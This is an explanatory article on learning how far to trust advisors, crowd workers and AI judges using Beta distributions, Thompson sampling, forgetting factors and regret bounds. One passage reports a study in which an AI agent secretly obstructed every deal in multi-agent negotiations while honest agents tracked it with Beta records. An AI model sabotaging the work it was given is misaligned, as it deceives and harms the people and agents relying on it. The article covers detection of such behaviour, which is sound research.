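# Learning how far to trust advisors and evaluators from their track records, with Beta priors and Thompson sampling

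## The problem, the Beta distribution and posterior sampling

A lender who consults outside advisors about loan applications, without knowing how good any of them is, has to learn whom to trust while already acting on their answers. Each advisor charges for an opinion, so asking all of them about every application costs too much. Suppose one advisor has answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a newcomer offers the same service. The newcomer might be better, but the lender can only find out by paying for some answers that may well be worse than the proven advisor's. A company that buys labels from crowd workers has the same problem, and so does a developer who uses several AI models to grade the output of another.

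A standard approach is to keep a probability distribution, the Beta distribution, over each advisor's accuracy and to choose whom to ask by drawing random values from these distributions. This way of choosing is called Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling.

In *MADDM* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2023), a paper on hiring advisors when nobody reveals the correct answer, a lender earns $90 on a $1,000 loan at 9% interest if the borrower repays and can lose $1,000 if the borrower defaults. On those figures, lending pays only if the chance of repayment is above 1,000/1,090, or about 92%. A lender who starts at even odds and hears "yes" from one advisor with 80% accuracy should put that chance at only 80%. So a loan like this can justify paying for several opinions, while a small, safe decision may need just one.

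### Trust as an estimate

A source is anyone or anything the system can ask for an answer, such as an advisor, a crowd worker, a teacher or an AI model acting as a judge. Its trustworthiness is the true probability that it answers a question correctly, which the lender does not know. Trust is the lender's current estimate of that probability. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, and in one of their examples three sources with trustworthiness 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 have trust values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Other writers use the terms more loosely. For example, Guo and colleagues use "trustworthiness" for the estimate.

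A single number is a poor way to hold trust. Eight right answers out of ten and 80 out of a hundred are the same share, but the second is much better evidence. The Beta distribution keeps both the share and the amount of evidence. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density is

f(p) = [Γ(α + β) / (Γ(α) · Γ(β))] · p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1), for p between 0 and 1.

Here p is a possible value of the source's trustworthiness. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and the fraction containing it only scales the curve so that the area under it is 1. When α = β = 1, both exponents are zero and the curve is flat, so every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

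The distribution before the evidence is the prior, and the distribution after it is the posterior. If a source has trustworthiness p, a particular run of r right and w wrong answers has probability p^r · (1 − p)^w. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior. The exponents simply add up, and the result is another Beta distribution:

Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + r, β + w).

Statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate. In practice it means that the system can store two numbers per source, the track record, and throw the rest away. Liu (2018), in *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective*, writes the procedure as a short loop: count the successes among the new interactions, add them to α, add the failures to β, and use the result as the prior for the next batch. The mean and variance follow directly from the parameters:

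mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / [(α + β)² · (α + β + 1)]

Suppose two advisors both start from Beta(1, 1). Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, call this a natural start because it is the uniform distribution, and Guo and colleagues use it too. The first advisor gives 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so its distribution becomes Beta(9, 3), with mean 9/12 = 0.75 and variance 27/1,872, or about 0.0144. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.12. The second advisor gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so its distribution becomes Beta(81, 21), with mean 81/102, or about 0.79, and standard deviation about 0.04.

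The range within two standard deviations of the mean is about 0.51 to 0.99 for the first advisor, so the lender can hardly rule out that this advisor is flipping a coin. For the second advisor, the range is 0.71 to 0.87. With ten times as many answers, the second advisor's standard deviation is about three times smaller, because the standard deviation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers.

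Neither mean is exactly 0.8 because the prior, Beta(1, 1), acts like two imaginary earlier answers, one right and one wrong, which move the mean towards 0.5. They shift it a little when there are ten real answers and hardly at all when there are a hundred. A lender who has met many advisors and found most of them close to useless might start from Beta(10, 10) instead, which acts like twenty imaginary answers.

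| Real answers | Posterior from Beta(1, 1) | Mean | Posterior from Beta(10, 10) | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | Beta(10, 10) | 0.50 |
| 8 right, 2 wrong | Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 | Beta(18, 12) | 0.60 |
| 80 right, 20 wrong | Beta(81, 21) | 0.79 | Beta(90, 30) | 0.75 |

With the stronger prior, the lender needs a hundred answers to reach the mean of 0.75 that it would reach after ten with the uniform prior. The delay guards against a lucky start if the lender's low opinion of advisors is right, but wastes ninety answers if that opinion is wrong.

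A weak prior can also slow learning. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, simulated a choice among three options whose success rates were drawn from Beta(1, 50), Beta(1, 100) and Beta(1, 200), so all three rarely succeeded. An algorithm that started from a uniform prior learned more slowly than one that started from the true distributions, and had higher regret, the shortfall relative to always using the best option. Under the uniform prior, each option's estimated success rate starts at 50 per cent, and the option must fail many times before the estimate falls to around one or two per cent.

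### Choosing whom to ask

Choosing repeatedly among options with unknown success rates, and learning about an option only by trying it, is the multi-armed bandit problem (the name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines). William Thompson proposed his solution in 1933, for clinical trials with two treatments. For sources that answer right or wrong it goes as follows, starting from a prior such as Beta(1, 1) for each source:

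1. For each source, draw one random value from its current Beta distribution.
2. Ask the source with the highest draw.
3. Check the answer. Add 1 to that source's α if it was right and 1 to its β if it was wrong, and leave the other records alone.
4. Repeat with the next question.

The draw in step 1 is a plausible value for the source's accuracy, not a simulated answer. Russo and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

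A greedy lender always asks the source with the highest mean, and so will not ask the newcomer anything as long as the proven advisor's mean stays above 0.5. A lender who uses Thompson sampling asks the newcomer the next question with probability 0.21, the probability that a draw from the newcomer's Beta(1, 1) exceeds a draw from the proven advisor's Beta(81, 21).

If the newcomer answers correctly, its record becomes Beta(2, 1) and its chance of getting the next question rises to 37%, while a wrong answer makes the record Beta(1, 2) and lowers the chance to 4%. The exploration cost of each question to the newcomer is whatever the lender loses by not using a better or cheaper source available. The probability that a source has the highest draw equals the probability, given the records, that it is the best one, so the method keeps this cost down by concentrating on sources that could still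 be the best.

In an example from Russo and colleagues, one option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, another 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in 5. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third options have the same success rate so far, but the second has been tried often enough to show that it is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third could still be better.

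### What the system gets to see

Step 3 of the algorithm assumes that someone can check the answer. The correct answer is called the ground truth, and a system may receive it immediately, late or never.

The easiest case is when the lender sees the outcome right away, as when an advisor estimates an applicant's income and the employer confirms the figure the same afternoon. Researchers have studied immediate outcomes the most, according to *Impatient Bandits* (2023), a paper on recommendation systems.

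A lender, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay. Wu and Wager (2022), in *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays*, studied how the unmodified algorithm handles such delays when it simply updates the posterior whenever an outcome arrives. They proved strong formal guarantees, and in their simulations the algorithm matched or beat methods that other researchers had designed for delays. Its randomness seems to be the reason. As *Impatient Bandits* explains, the main rival methods, which pick the option with the highest optimistic estimate, are deterministic and rely on quickly changing beliefs to vary their choices. While no outcomes arrive, such a method tends to keep picking the same option, whereas random draws keep spreading the questions over every source that might be the best.

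The lender can also use partial evidence before the loan's final outcome is known. A missed second instalment is not yet a default, but it is evidence about the advisor who recommended the loan. The later *Impatient Bandits* (2025) keeps a posterior over all the intermediate outcomes as well as the final one, so early signs can shift the estimates.

The lender never learns the ground truth for applicants it turns away. This also makes the late outcomes lopsided, since a bad "yes" eventually shows up as a default but a bad "no" that the lender follows is never detected. Guo and colleagues study the hardest case, in which the system never learns the correct answer to any question. They point out that earlier bandit methods for choosing advisors assumed the ground truth was available after every decision. Without it, the system has to score its sources against its own best guess, inferred from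 what they said. This is circular, because the guess depends on how far the system trusts each source, and that trust depends on earlier guesses.

### Changing old records

Retrospective recalibration means using later evidence to revise a source's track record for answers it has already given. Three different operations fit that description.

Outcomes can be added late. Suppose an advisor recommends a loan in March and the borrower defaults in November. The advisor's β then goes up by 1. Because the update only adds counts, the November record is exactly what it would have been if the outcome had arrived in March, as long as old evidence does not lose weight over time. The delay does harm through the choices the lender made in between, which relied on a record that was too favorable to the advisor.

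A lender who sees no outcomes can still re-score old answers with revised trust. For example, suppose advisors A, B and C once judged the same application, and A said yes while B and C said no. The lender trusted all three equally, inferred "no", and marked A wrong and the other two right. Since then A has done well on other questions and B and C have done badly, so the lender now gives A more weight than B and C combined. The inferred answer to the old question changes to "yes", and the lender now marks A right and B and C wrong. Guo and colleagues include a similar step, the "review update", which re-scores the stored answers until the trust estimates settle. Re-scoring takes only computing time, but it adds no new information about any borrower. If the revised trust is mistaken, the lender will carry the mistake back into old records that were right.

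The lender can also put an old application to the same advisor again, or to a better one, and correct the records if the new answer differs. This does bring in new evidence, but the lender has to pay for it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses a similar approach, in which AI judges label a set of items and people also label a randomly chosen part of the set. The experiments aimed for human labels on 5, 10 or 15% of the items (500, 1,000 or 1,500 labels). The method's statistical guarantees held even when the simulated judges made largely the same mistakes, because the guarantees depend on the random audits and not on the judges' accuracy. However, the audits are meant to produce a sound overall estimate, not to correct each judge's track record.

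### What the simple model assumes

Counting right and wrong answers is exact Bayesian reasoning only if the sources meet certain conditions. The first is that a source's accuracy is fixed, so an answer from two years ago is as informative as one from yesterday. Russo and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for the bandit problem. Liu derives the Beta model from a more general one by setting trustworthiness at each step equal to trustworthiness at the step before. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, were already worried about sellers who change their behaviour over time.

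The model also assumes that errors are independent. A given source is equally likely to be wrong on every application, and a mistake on one does not make a mistake on the next more likely. When the lender combines answers from several sources, the model also assumes that if A is wrong about an applicant, B is no more likely than usual to be wrong about the same applicant. Bai and colleagues rely on this second assumption when they multiply the sources' probabilities together.

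Finally, each source has a single accuracy for all questions, whether the loan is for a car or a house and whether the applicant will repay or default. In a town where 80% of borrowers repay, an advisor who says yes to everyone can therefore end up with the same Beta(81, 21) as one who correctly identifies both good and bad borrowers 80% of the time.

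## The Beta reputation system: keeping a track record that can fade

Jøsang and Ismail kept the Beta distribution but let old evidence lose weight, to cope with sources that change. They designed their system for online markets such as eBay, where the source is a trader and a completed transaction takes the place of an answer. After each transaction, the two parties rate each other. A central server adds the ratings to their records, and other traders look up their scores before deciding whether to deal with them.

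### From feedback to a score

Satisfaction with a purchase comes in degrees, so each piece of feedback is a pair of numbers, r for satisfaction and s for dissatisfaction. A buyer whose parcel arrived late but intact might give r = 0.5 and s = 0.5. The server adds up all the r's and all the s's for a trader and takes the mean of Beta(r + 1, s + 1) as the score:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

Seven good transactions and one bad one give a score of 8/10 = 0.8. For display, Jøsang and Ismail rescale this to run from −1 to 1, which gives a newcomer a score of 0.

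Since most people find a single rating easier to give than a pair, a buyer can instead enter one value v between −1 and 1. The server then converts it using a weight w:

r = w(1 + v)/2 and s = w(1 − v)/2.

The weight w can depend on the price. If a site sets w to the price divided by $100, twenty perfect $5 sales add only as much to a seller's record as one perfect $100 sale. This makes it harder to build a good reputation by selling cheap items.

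The server can also discount feedback according to the standing of whoever gives it. If the rater's own record is (R, S), feedback of (r, s) shrinks to

r′ = 2Rr / [(S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R],

and s′ has the same form with s in place of r in the numerator. One fully positive rating, (1, 0), keeps nearly all its weight if the rater has 1,000 good transactions and no bad ones. It counts as 0.5 if the rater has three good ones and no bad ones, as 0.29 with three of each, and as nothing if the rater has no record. Praise from freshly opened accounts is therefore worthless. But if a site applied this rule from its first day, no record could ever start, so it needs some raters that it trusts on other grounds. The rule also assumes that a good trader is an honest rater, which need not be true.

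### What forgetting does to the evidence

Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old totals by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, each time new feedback arrives:

new r = λ · old r + latest r, and likewise for s.

With λ = 1 the server forgets nothing, and with λ = 0 it keeps only the last rating. If each piece of feedback has weight 1, the total evidence after n pieces is

1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ),

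which stays below 1/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.9 that limit is 10.

Suppose the lender applies λ = 0.9 to an advisor who is right 80% of the time. The record settles around 8 right and 2 wrong, which gives Beta(9, 3), with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.12. The lender had the same estimate after the first ten answers, and a thousand more will not improve it. The mean stays at 0.75 rather than 0.80 because the prior's two imaginary answers keep their full weight while the evidence fades. For the same reason, the mean for an advisor who is always right never exceeds 11/12.

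| Forgetting factor | Limit on total evidence | Typical posterior for an 80% source | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | Beta(2.6, 1.4) | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | Beta(3.7, 1.7) | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 10 | Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 100 | Beta(81, 21) | 0.79 | 0.04 |

These are typical values, and the actual record fluctuates around them. With λ = 0.9, the lender's trust will mostly vary between 0.60 and 0.90 even though the advisor has not changed. A long run of right answers can also temporarily narrow the posterior, to a standard deviation of about 0.08 at the lowest.

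Because of this width, a lender who uses Thompson sampling will keep following the worse advisor some of the time. Suppose a second advisor is right 70% of the time, so that its record settles near Beta(8, 4). When both records are at their typical values, the worse advisor has the higher draw 32% of the time, however long the two have worked for the lender. With λ = 0.99 the figure is about 5%, and without forgetting it falls towards zero.

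Forgetting helps when a source changes. Jøsang and Ismail give the example of a trader who receives 25 entirely good ratings and then 25 entirely bad ones. Without forgetting, the score rises to 0.96 and falls to 0.5 only after all 25 bad ratings. With λ = 0.9, it rises to 0.91, drops below 0.5 at the seventh bad rating and ends at 0.14.

Evidence can also fade with time instead of with each new rating. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) applies the factor once per period. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a system for AI agents in which evidence decays continuously towards the prior, so an inactive source's mean drifts back to 0.5. The protocol in *Deliberative Curation* (2026) shrinks α and β themselves, including the prior, so an inactive source's mean stays the same and only the distribution around it widens.

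How evidence fades affects exploration. If it fades only when an advisor answers, the record of an advisor the lender has stopped asking stays the same, and one who has since improved will seldom get a chance to show it. If it fades with time, that advisor's distribution widens until it occasionally produces the highest draw again.

### When decay helps and when it hurts

In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) worked out how accurate a fading record is when the source changes. They modeled the source as a hidden Markov model. The source is always in one of several states, each with its own probability of a right answer, and between answers it may move to another state with fixed probabilities. The system has access only to the answers, not to the states.

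They measure error as the squared difference between the true probability that the next answer is right, given the source's current state, and the mean of the fading Beta record, averaged over the long run. They derive an exact formula for this error that holds for any forgetting factor below 1 and any such model in which the source keeps returning to every state without a fixed cycle.

Their main example has four states, in which the source is right 100%, 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. It stays in its state with a given probability and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. For this example the formula gives the following errors:

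| Probability of staying | Factor 0.6 | Factor 0.9 | Factor close to 1 | Best factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.000 | close to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.109 | about 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.141 | about 0.87 |
| 0.999 | 0.037 | 0.009 | 0.145 | about 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.000 | close to 1 |

In the first row, the source is equally likely to be in any state next, so recent answers are no more informative than old ones and forgetting only discards data. ElSalamouny and colleagues found that full memory was best whenever the probability of staying in the same state was below 0.5. Forgetting helps when the source changes occasionally but usually stays in the same state. When the probability of staying is 0.99, the source changes about once every hundred answers. The estimate from a full record then converges on 0.5, the average of the four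 states, and is typically off by 0.38 (the square root of 0.141). The best forgetting factor reduces that error to about 0.14.

In the last two rows, full memory does worst when changes are very rare and perfectly when there are none. These results are consistent because the errors describe the long run. Over tens of thousands of answers, a source that changes once in a thousand will have passed through every state many times. A lender who will put only 200 questions to such an advisor will probably see no change, and is better off with a longer memory than the table suggests.

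Choosing the factor is therefore difficult. ElSalamouny and colleagues quote a rule from Buchegger and Le Boudec, 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of answers over which behaviour stays constant, but object that nobody explains how to estimate m. Even with the correct m, the rule can give a poor factor. If the probability of staying in the same state is 0.99, m is about 100 and the rule gives a factor of 0.99. The error is then 0.080, nearly four times the minimum, because for much of the time spent in each state, such a long memory still includes many answers from the previous one. ElSalamouny and colleagues would prefer to model the hidden states directly.

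*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) shows how much forgetting can hurt when nobody changes. Five AI agents negotiated twenty projects in a row, and the same agent secretly tried to prevent any deal each time. After each project the honest agents counted the others' cooperative and obstructive acts, and a program updated Beta records with a forgetting factor of 0.9. When the researchers recomputed the records with other factors, the honest agents ranked the saboteur last in 86.5% of assessments at 0.5, 91.0% at 0.9 and 89.8% with no forgetting. The average gap in trust between honest agents and the saboteur grew steadily as forgetting decreased, from 0.178 at 0.5 to 0.296 with no forgetting. Forgetting therefore did little harm here at 0.9 and noticeably more at 0.5.

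### Sources that cash in a good record

In the hidden Markov model, a source changes at random, regardless of its score, but a dishonest source can choose when to change. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and by making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through, but nothing in the ratings had indicated fraud.

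Forgetting doesn't prevent the first fraud, because the trader's record before it is spotless at any λ. It does limit how many more the trader can commit, as the drop below 0.5 after seven bad ratings shows. But it also makes a good reputation easier to rebuild. After 25 good and 25 bad ratings, a trader needs 78 more good ones to return to 0.8 without forgetting, and only 18 with λ = 0.9. A trader who plans to cheat repeatedly may well prefer a market that uses forgetting.

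*TrustGuard* (Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, 2005) simulated such traders on a peer-to-peer network. It defined an attacker's cost as the long-run average of its actual honesty minus the trust it receives. The cost rises when the attacker works honestly but is not yet trusted, and falls when it cheats while still trusted. The attackers alternated between good and bad behaviour every 10 time units. When the system kept the last 5, 10 or 15 units of history, the attackers' costs were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. An attacker who knows the length of the history does best to switch between good and bad behaviour at exactly that interval.

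Srivatsa and colleagues suggest making trust fall faster than it rises. Their score combines the source's current behaviour, its history, and the difference between the two, which gets a larger weight when current behaviour is worse than the history. One experiment used weights of 0.2 for current behaviour, 0.8 for history, and either 0.2 for a drop or 0.05 for a rise. If a source has a history of 0.9 and its current behaviour drops to 0.1, its score falls to 0.58, whereas the first two terms alone would give 0.74. If a source has a history of 0.1 and its current behaviour rises to 0.9, its score reaches only 0.30.

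They also lengthen the memory with little storage, by keeping averages over periods that double in length as they go further back. Eight numbers cover about 256 intervals. In their simulation, an attacker who had misbehaved for 100 time units recovered its score within 10 more under a ten-unit memory, but not under this scheme. A patient attacker can still outlast this memory by behaving well for 256 intervals. All of this depends on prompt feedback. If complaints take months to arrive, as loan defaults do, the attacker can keep cheating in the meantime with its score intact.

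### Forgetting only after evidence of change

*A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that trust models still handle changing behaviour with forgetting factors and sliding windows, which discard everything older than a set age. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) argues that to catch a source that repeatedly builds up a reputation and then exploits it, a system must compare the source's short-term and long-term behaviour, so it has to store past scores as well as the current one.

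Gulati, Wang and Au (2026), in *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?*, build a similar comparison into Thompson sampling. Their algorithm keeps two Beta records for each option. One holds the full history, and the other fades by a factor of 0.995 per round, which gives it a memory of about 200 rounds. At first only the full record affects the choice. For each of a range of possible change points, the algorithm calculates how many times more probable the results are if the success rate changed at that point than if it never changed. The fading record also affects the choice once a weighted average of these ratios reaches the number of options divided by the tolerated false-alarm rate. With four options and a tolerance of 5%, that threshold is 80. If success rates come from a uniform prior and never change, the chance that any option ever reaches the threshold is at most 5%.

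Gulati and colleagues compared this cautious version with an otherwise identical one that could start forgetting as soon as recent results disagreed with the full record. In 1,820 simulated settings without change, the cautious version fell short of the best option by an average of 1.2 percentage points per round, compared with 2.9 for the other version. In 16,380 settings with change, the cautious version again had lower regret (0.039 against 0.054), although the other version did better when there were only four options.

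On a second set of changing environments, taken from earlier research, the order reversed, with the eager version having lower regret (0.141) than the cautious one (0.153). Never forgetting led to much higher regret, 0.216. A simple sliding window combined with optimistic estimates instead of random draws had the lowest regret on that set, 0.100.

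## Thompson sampling among sources whose answers are checked

If the advisors do not change, the lender can keep complete records, and the difficulty is finding the best advisor without asking the others too many questions. In the simplest case, the lender asks one advisor per question, all advisors charge the same, and the lender can check each answer before the next question arrives.

Doctors face the same difficulty in Thompson's 1933 problem of choosing between two treatments. A doctor who commits to whichever treatment is ahead after a few patients may well choose the worse one. A long trial that splits the patients evenly will find the better treatment, but half the patients will get the worse one. Thompson proposed giving each treatment a share of the patients that rises with the probability, given the results so far, that it is the better one.

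### A newcomer against a proven advisor

The newcomer's 0.21 chance of getting the next question follows directly from the two records, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(81, 21). Call the proven advisor's draw v. The newcomer's draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds v with probability 1 − v. Averaging over the values v can take gives

1 − mean of Beta(81, 21) = 1 − 81/102 = 21/102 ≈ 0.21.

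If the newcomer answers correctly, its record becomes Beta(2, 1), and a draw from it exceeds v with probability 1 − v². The average of v² is (81 · 82)/(102 · 103), or about 0.63, so the newcomer's average probability of exceeding v is about 0.37. If it answers wrongly, its record becomes Beta(1, 2) and the probability is (1 − v)², which averages (21 · 22)/(102 · 103), or about 0.04. A second wrong answer multiplies that average by 23/104.

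| Newcomer's answers | Record | Mean | Chance of the next question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1 right | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 3 right | Beta(4, 1) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 right, 1 wrong | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 1 wrong | Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 2 wrong | Beta(1, 3) | 0.25 | 0.01 |

An advisor with one right and one wrong answer has the same mean estimated accuracy as one with no record, but is only about half as likely to get the next question, because the wrong answer makes a very high accuracy less plausible.

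The first time the lender asks the newcomer instead of the proven advisor, it gets 0.29 fewer right answers on average, the difference between the two means. The lender makes this choice with the same probability, 0.21, whether it has ten thousand questions left or one. With one question left, it can't use anything it learns about the newcomer, so a lender who planned ahead would ask the proven advisor.

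### Regret and the least that learning can cost

Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, write the expected regret as a sum over the sources:

regret = sum of (gap × expected number of questions to that source).

A source's gap is the best source's trustworthiness minus its own. If the best advisor is right 80% of the time and the lender asks 50 questions of one who is right 70% of the time, the regret is 5, meaning five fewer right answers on average.

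In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that regret cannot stay below a certain level. Suppose an algorithm does reasonably well whatever the sources' accuracies are. (This condition excludes a lender who always asks the same advisor, which costs nothing if that advisor happens to be the best.) Over a large number T of questions, such an algorithm must ask a source with trustworthiness p at least about

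ln T / d(p, p*)

times, where p* is the trustworthiness of the best source and

d(p, p*) = p · ln(p/p*) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p*)].

The quantity d measures how much each answer helps, on average, to distinguish the source from one as good as the best. Suppose an advisor is right 70% of the time and the best is right 80% of the time. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favor of 70% over 80% by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Since 70% of the advisor's answers are right, the logarithm of the odds grows by an average of 0.028 per answer, which is d(0.7, 0.8).

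The lender needs odds of roughly T to 1 before it can safely drop an advisor. If it wrongly drops the best one, it loses something on every remaining question, so the chance of that mistake has to be around 1/T. For 1,000 questions, the lender needs odds of 1,000 to 1. The log odds grow by 0.028 per answer, so this takes ln 1,000 / 0.028, or about 245 answers. For an advisor who is right half the time, they grow by 0.223 per answer, and the lender needs only about 31 answers.

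| Trustworthiness (best source: 0.8) | Questions out of 1,000 | Loss per question | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 245 | 0.1 | 24.5 |
| 0.6 | 66 | 0.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 0.3 | 9.3 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.6 | 5.0 |

An advisor nearly as good as the best one therefore causes more total loss than a bad one, even though each question to it loses less. For small gaps, d is roughly proportional to the square of the gap. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions and halves the loss on each, so the total loss about doubles.

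These figures are only a guide, since the bound describes what happens as T grows very large. For an advisor who is right 75% of the time, the formula gives 936 questions out of 1,000, although a lender who chose by tossing a coin would ask the worse advisor only about 500 times. When two sources are that close, the lender runs out of questions before telling them apart, but the loss is small. Always asking an advisor with trustworthiness 0.79 would give 10 fewer right answers in 1,000 than always asking the better one.

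The bound grows with the logarithm of T, so the worse advisor's share of the questions shrinks as T increases. Going from 1,000 questions to 10,000 sends only about 82 more to the 0.7 advisor. With a forgetting factor below 1, the worse advisor keeps getting a fixed share.

Thompson sampling had no strong guarantees until 2011, although Agrawal and Goyal report that Microsoft was already using the idea to predict clicks on search ads. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos proved in *Thompson Sampling* (2012) that, for right-or-wrong outcomes, its regret grows at the rate of the Lai–Robbins bound, the lowest long-run rate possible for an algorithm that must work for every set of sources. Agrawal and Goyal found a simpler proof. Both proofs apply to sources with any fixed accuracies, so the lender can start from Beta(1, 1) even if it doesn't match how good advisors tend to be.

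Agrawal and Goyal also bounded the regret for the least favorable gaps between sources. With N sources and T questions, it is at most a constant times √(N · T · ln T), and no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(N · T). With many sources and few questions, the upper bound can be too large to be informative. *SNARE* (2026), a system that generates tests for coding agents, uses Thompson sampling with 120 options and 500 rounds. Leaving out the constant, the formula gives about 610, but regret over 500 rounds cannot exceed 500. The paper instead justifies using Thompson sampling by its record in earlier experiments.

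### At most twice as many mistakes

Sellke and Valiant (2026) proved in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes, on average, as any other policy, even one that knows how many questions are left and plans perfectly. The lender makes a mistake whenever it asks a source other than the best one, whether or not the answer or the lender's decision turns out to be right. The guarantee holds for any number of questions. Guha and Munagala conjectured the theorem in 2014 and proved the case of two sources. Sellke and Valiant credit the general proof to an early version of GPT-5.6.

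The result is easy to check for a single question. If q is the probability, given the records, that a source is the best, Thompson sampling asks that source with probability q. It therefore picks the best source with probability equal to the sum of q² over all the sources. In the newcomer example the q's are 0.79 and 0.21, so the chance of a mistake is 1 − (0.79² + 0.21²), or about 0.33, compared with 0.21 for asking the proven advisor. The ratio of these chances approaches 2 as one source becomes a clearer favorite, so no factor smaller than 2 could hold in general. At 99% against 1%, for example, the chances are 0.0198 and 0.01.

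With more questions to come, the difficulty is that a cleverer policy might ask whichever source teaches it the most and make fewer mistakes later. Sellke and Valiant show that the advantage is limited. Suppose n + 1 questions remain. They prove that even the best policy makes at least this many mistakes on average:

half of Thompson sampling's chance of a mistake now + the fewest mistakes possible over the other n questions, starting from the records that Thompson sampling's question would produce.

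The factor of two follows by induction. If Thompson sampling's expected mistakes over n questions are at most twice the minimum, whatever the starting records, then its expected mistakes over n + 1 questions are at most its chance of a mistake on the first plus twice the minimum for the remaining n. By the inequality, this sum is at most twice the minimum for all n + 1. The proof of the inequality uses two independent copies of the world that fit the same records, and swaps between them all the sources that the competing policy would not ask.

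The theorem has several assumptions:

- The lender's prior describes the population that the advisors really come from. The factor of two is an average over that population, so it can fail for a particular set of advisors, and it doesn't cover a lender who starts from Beta(1, 1) when most advisors are useless.
- The sources are independent under the prior, so checking one advisor's answer reveals nothing about another. Two advisors who trained at the same firm might break this.
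- A source's next answer doesn't depend on how long the lender waits before asking. An advisor may improve with practice on the lender's questions, but not by working for somebody else in the meantime.
- A best source exists, which is automatic when their number is finite.

The guarantee holds even if a single source's answers depend on each other, which the simple Beta model doesn't allow. It also holds if later questions count for less, or if the lender doesn't know when the questions will end. But all mistakes count equally, so making few mistakes is not the same as having low regret. Asking an advisor who is right 79.9% of the time instead of one who is right 80% of the time counts as much as asking one who is always wrong.

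### Unlucky starts

Suppose the newcomer is right 90% of the time and should get all the questions. If its first answer happens to be wrong, its chance of getting the next question falls to 4%, and it waits about 23 questions for another try. If that answer is wrong too, it waits roughly another hundred. A newcomer with a lucky start gets more questions straight away, and its answers soon correct the estimate of its accuracy if that was too high.

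Denrell and March (2001) called this asymmetry the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They argued that people and organizations can look averse to risk and novelty only because they repeat what has worked.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proved that the effect makes every source's raw success rate too low on average, provided two conditions hold. First, a better success rate must never reduce a source's chance of getting the next question, all else being equal. Second, if the lender passes over a source, that source's answers must not affect which of the others the lender asks. Thompson sampling meets both conditions.

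Their smallest example has two sources, A and B, and three questions. The lender asks each source one question, then puts the third to whichever did better, or to A if they tie. Suppose both have trustworthiness 0.8. If A's first answer is right, A always gets the third question, and its success rate drops from 1 to 0.9 on average. If A's first answer is wrong, A gets the third question only when B was wrong too, so 80% of the time its success rate stays at zero. A's average success rate is therefore 0.736 instead of 0.8.

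Nie and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling with five options 10,000 times, for 100 rounds each. At least three of the five averages were too low in 67% of runs, compared with an expected 50% if each were equally likely to be too high or too low.

This can happen even if the lender never drops a source completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries something twice, then ten more times if the average result was positive or once more if it was negative. When the results come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of such learners end up with a negative average.

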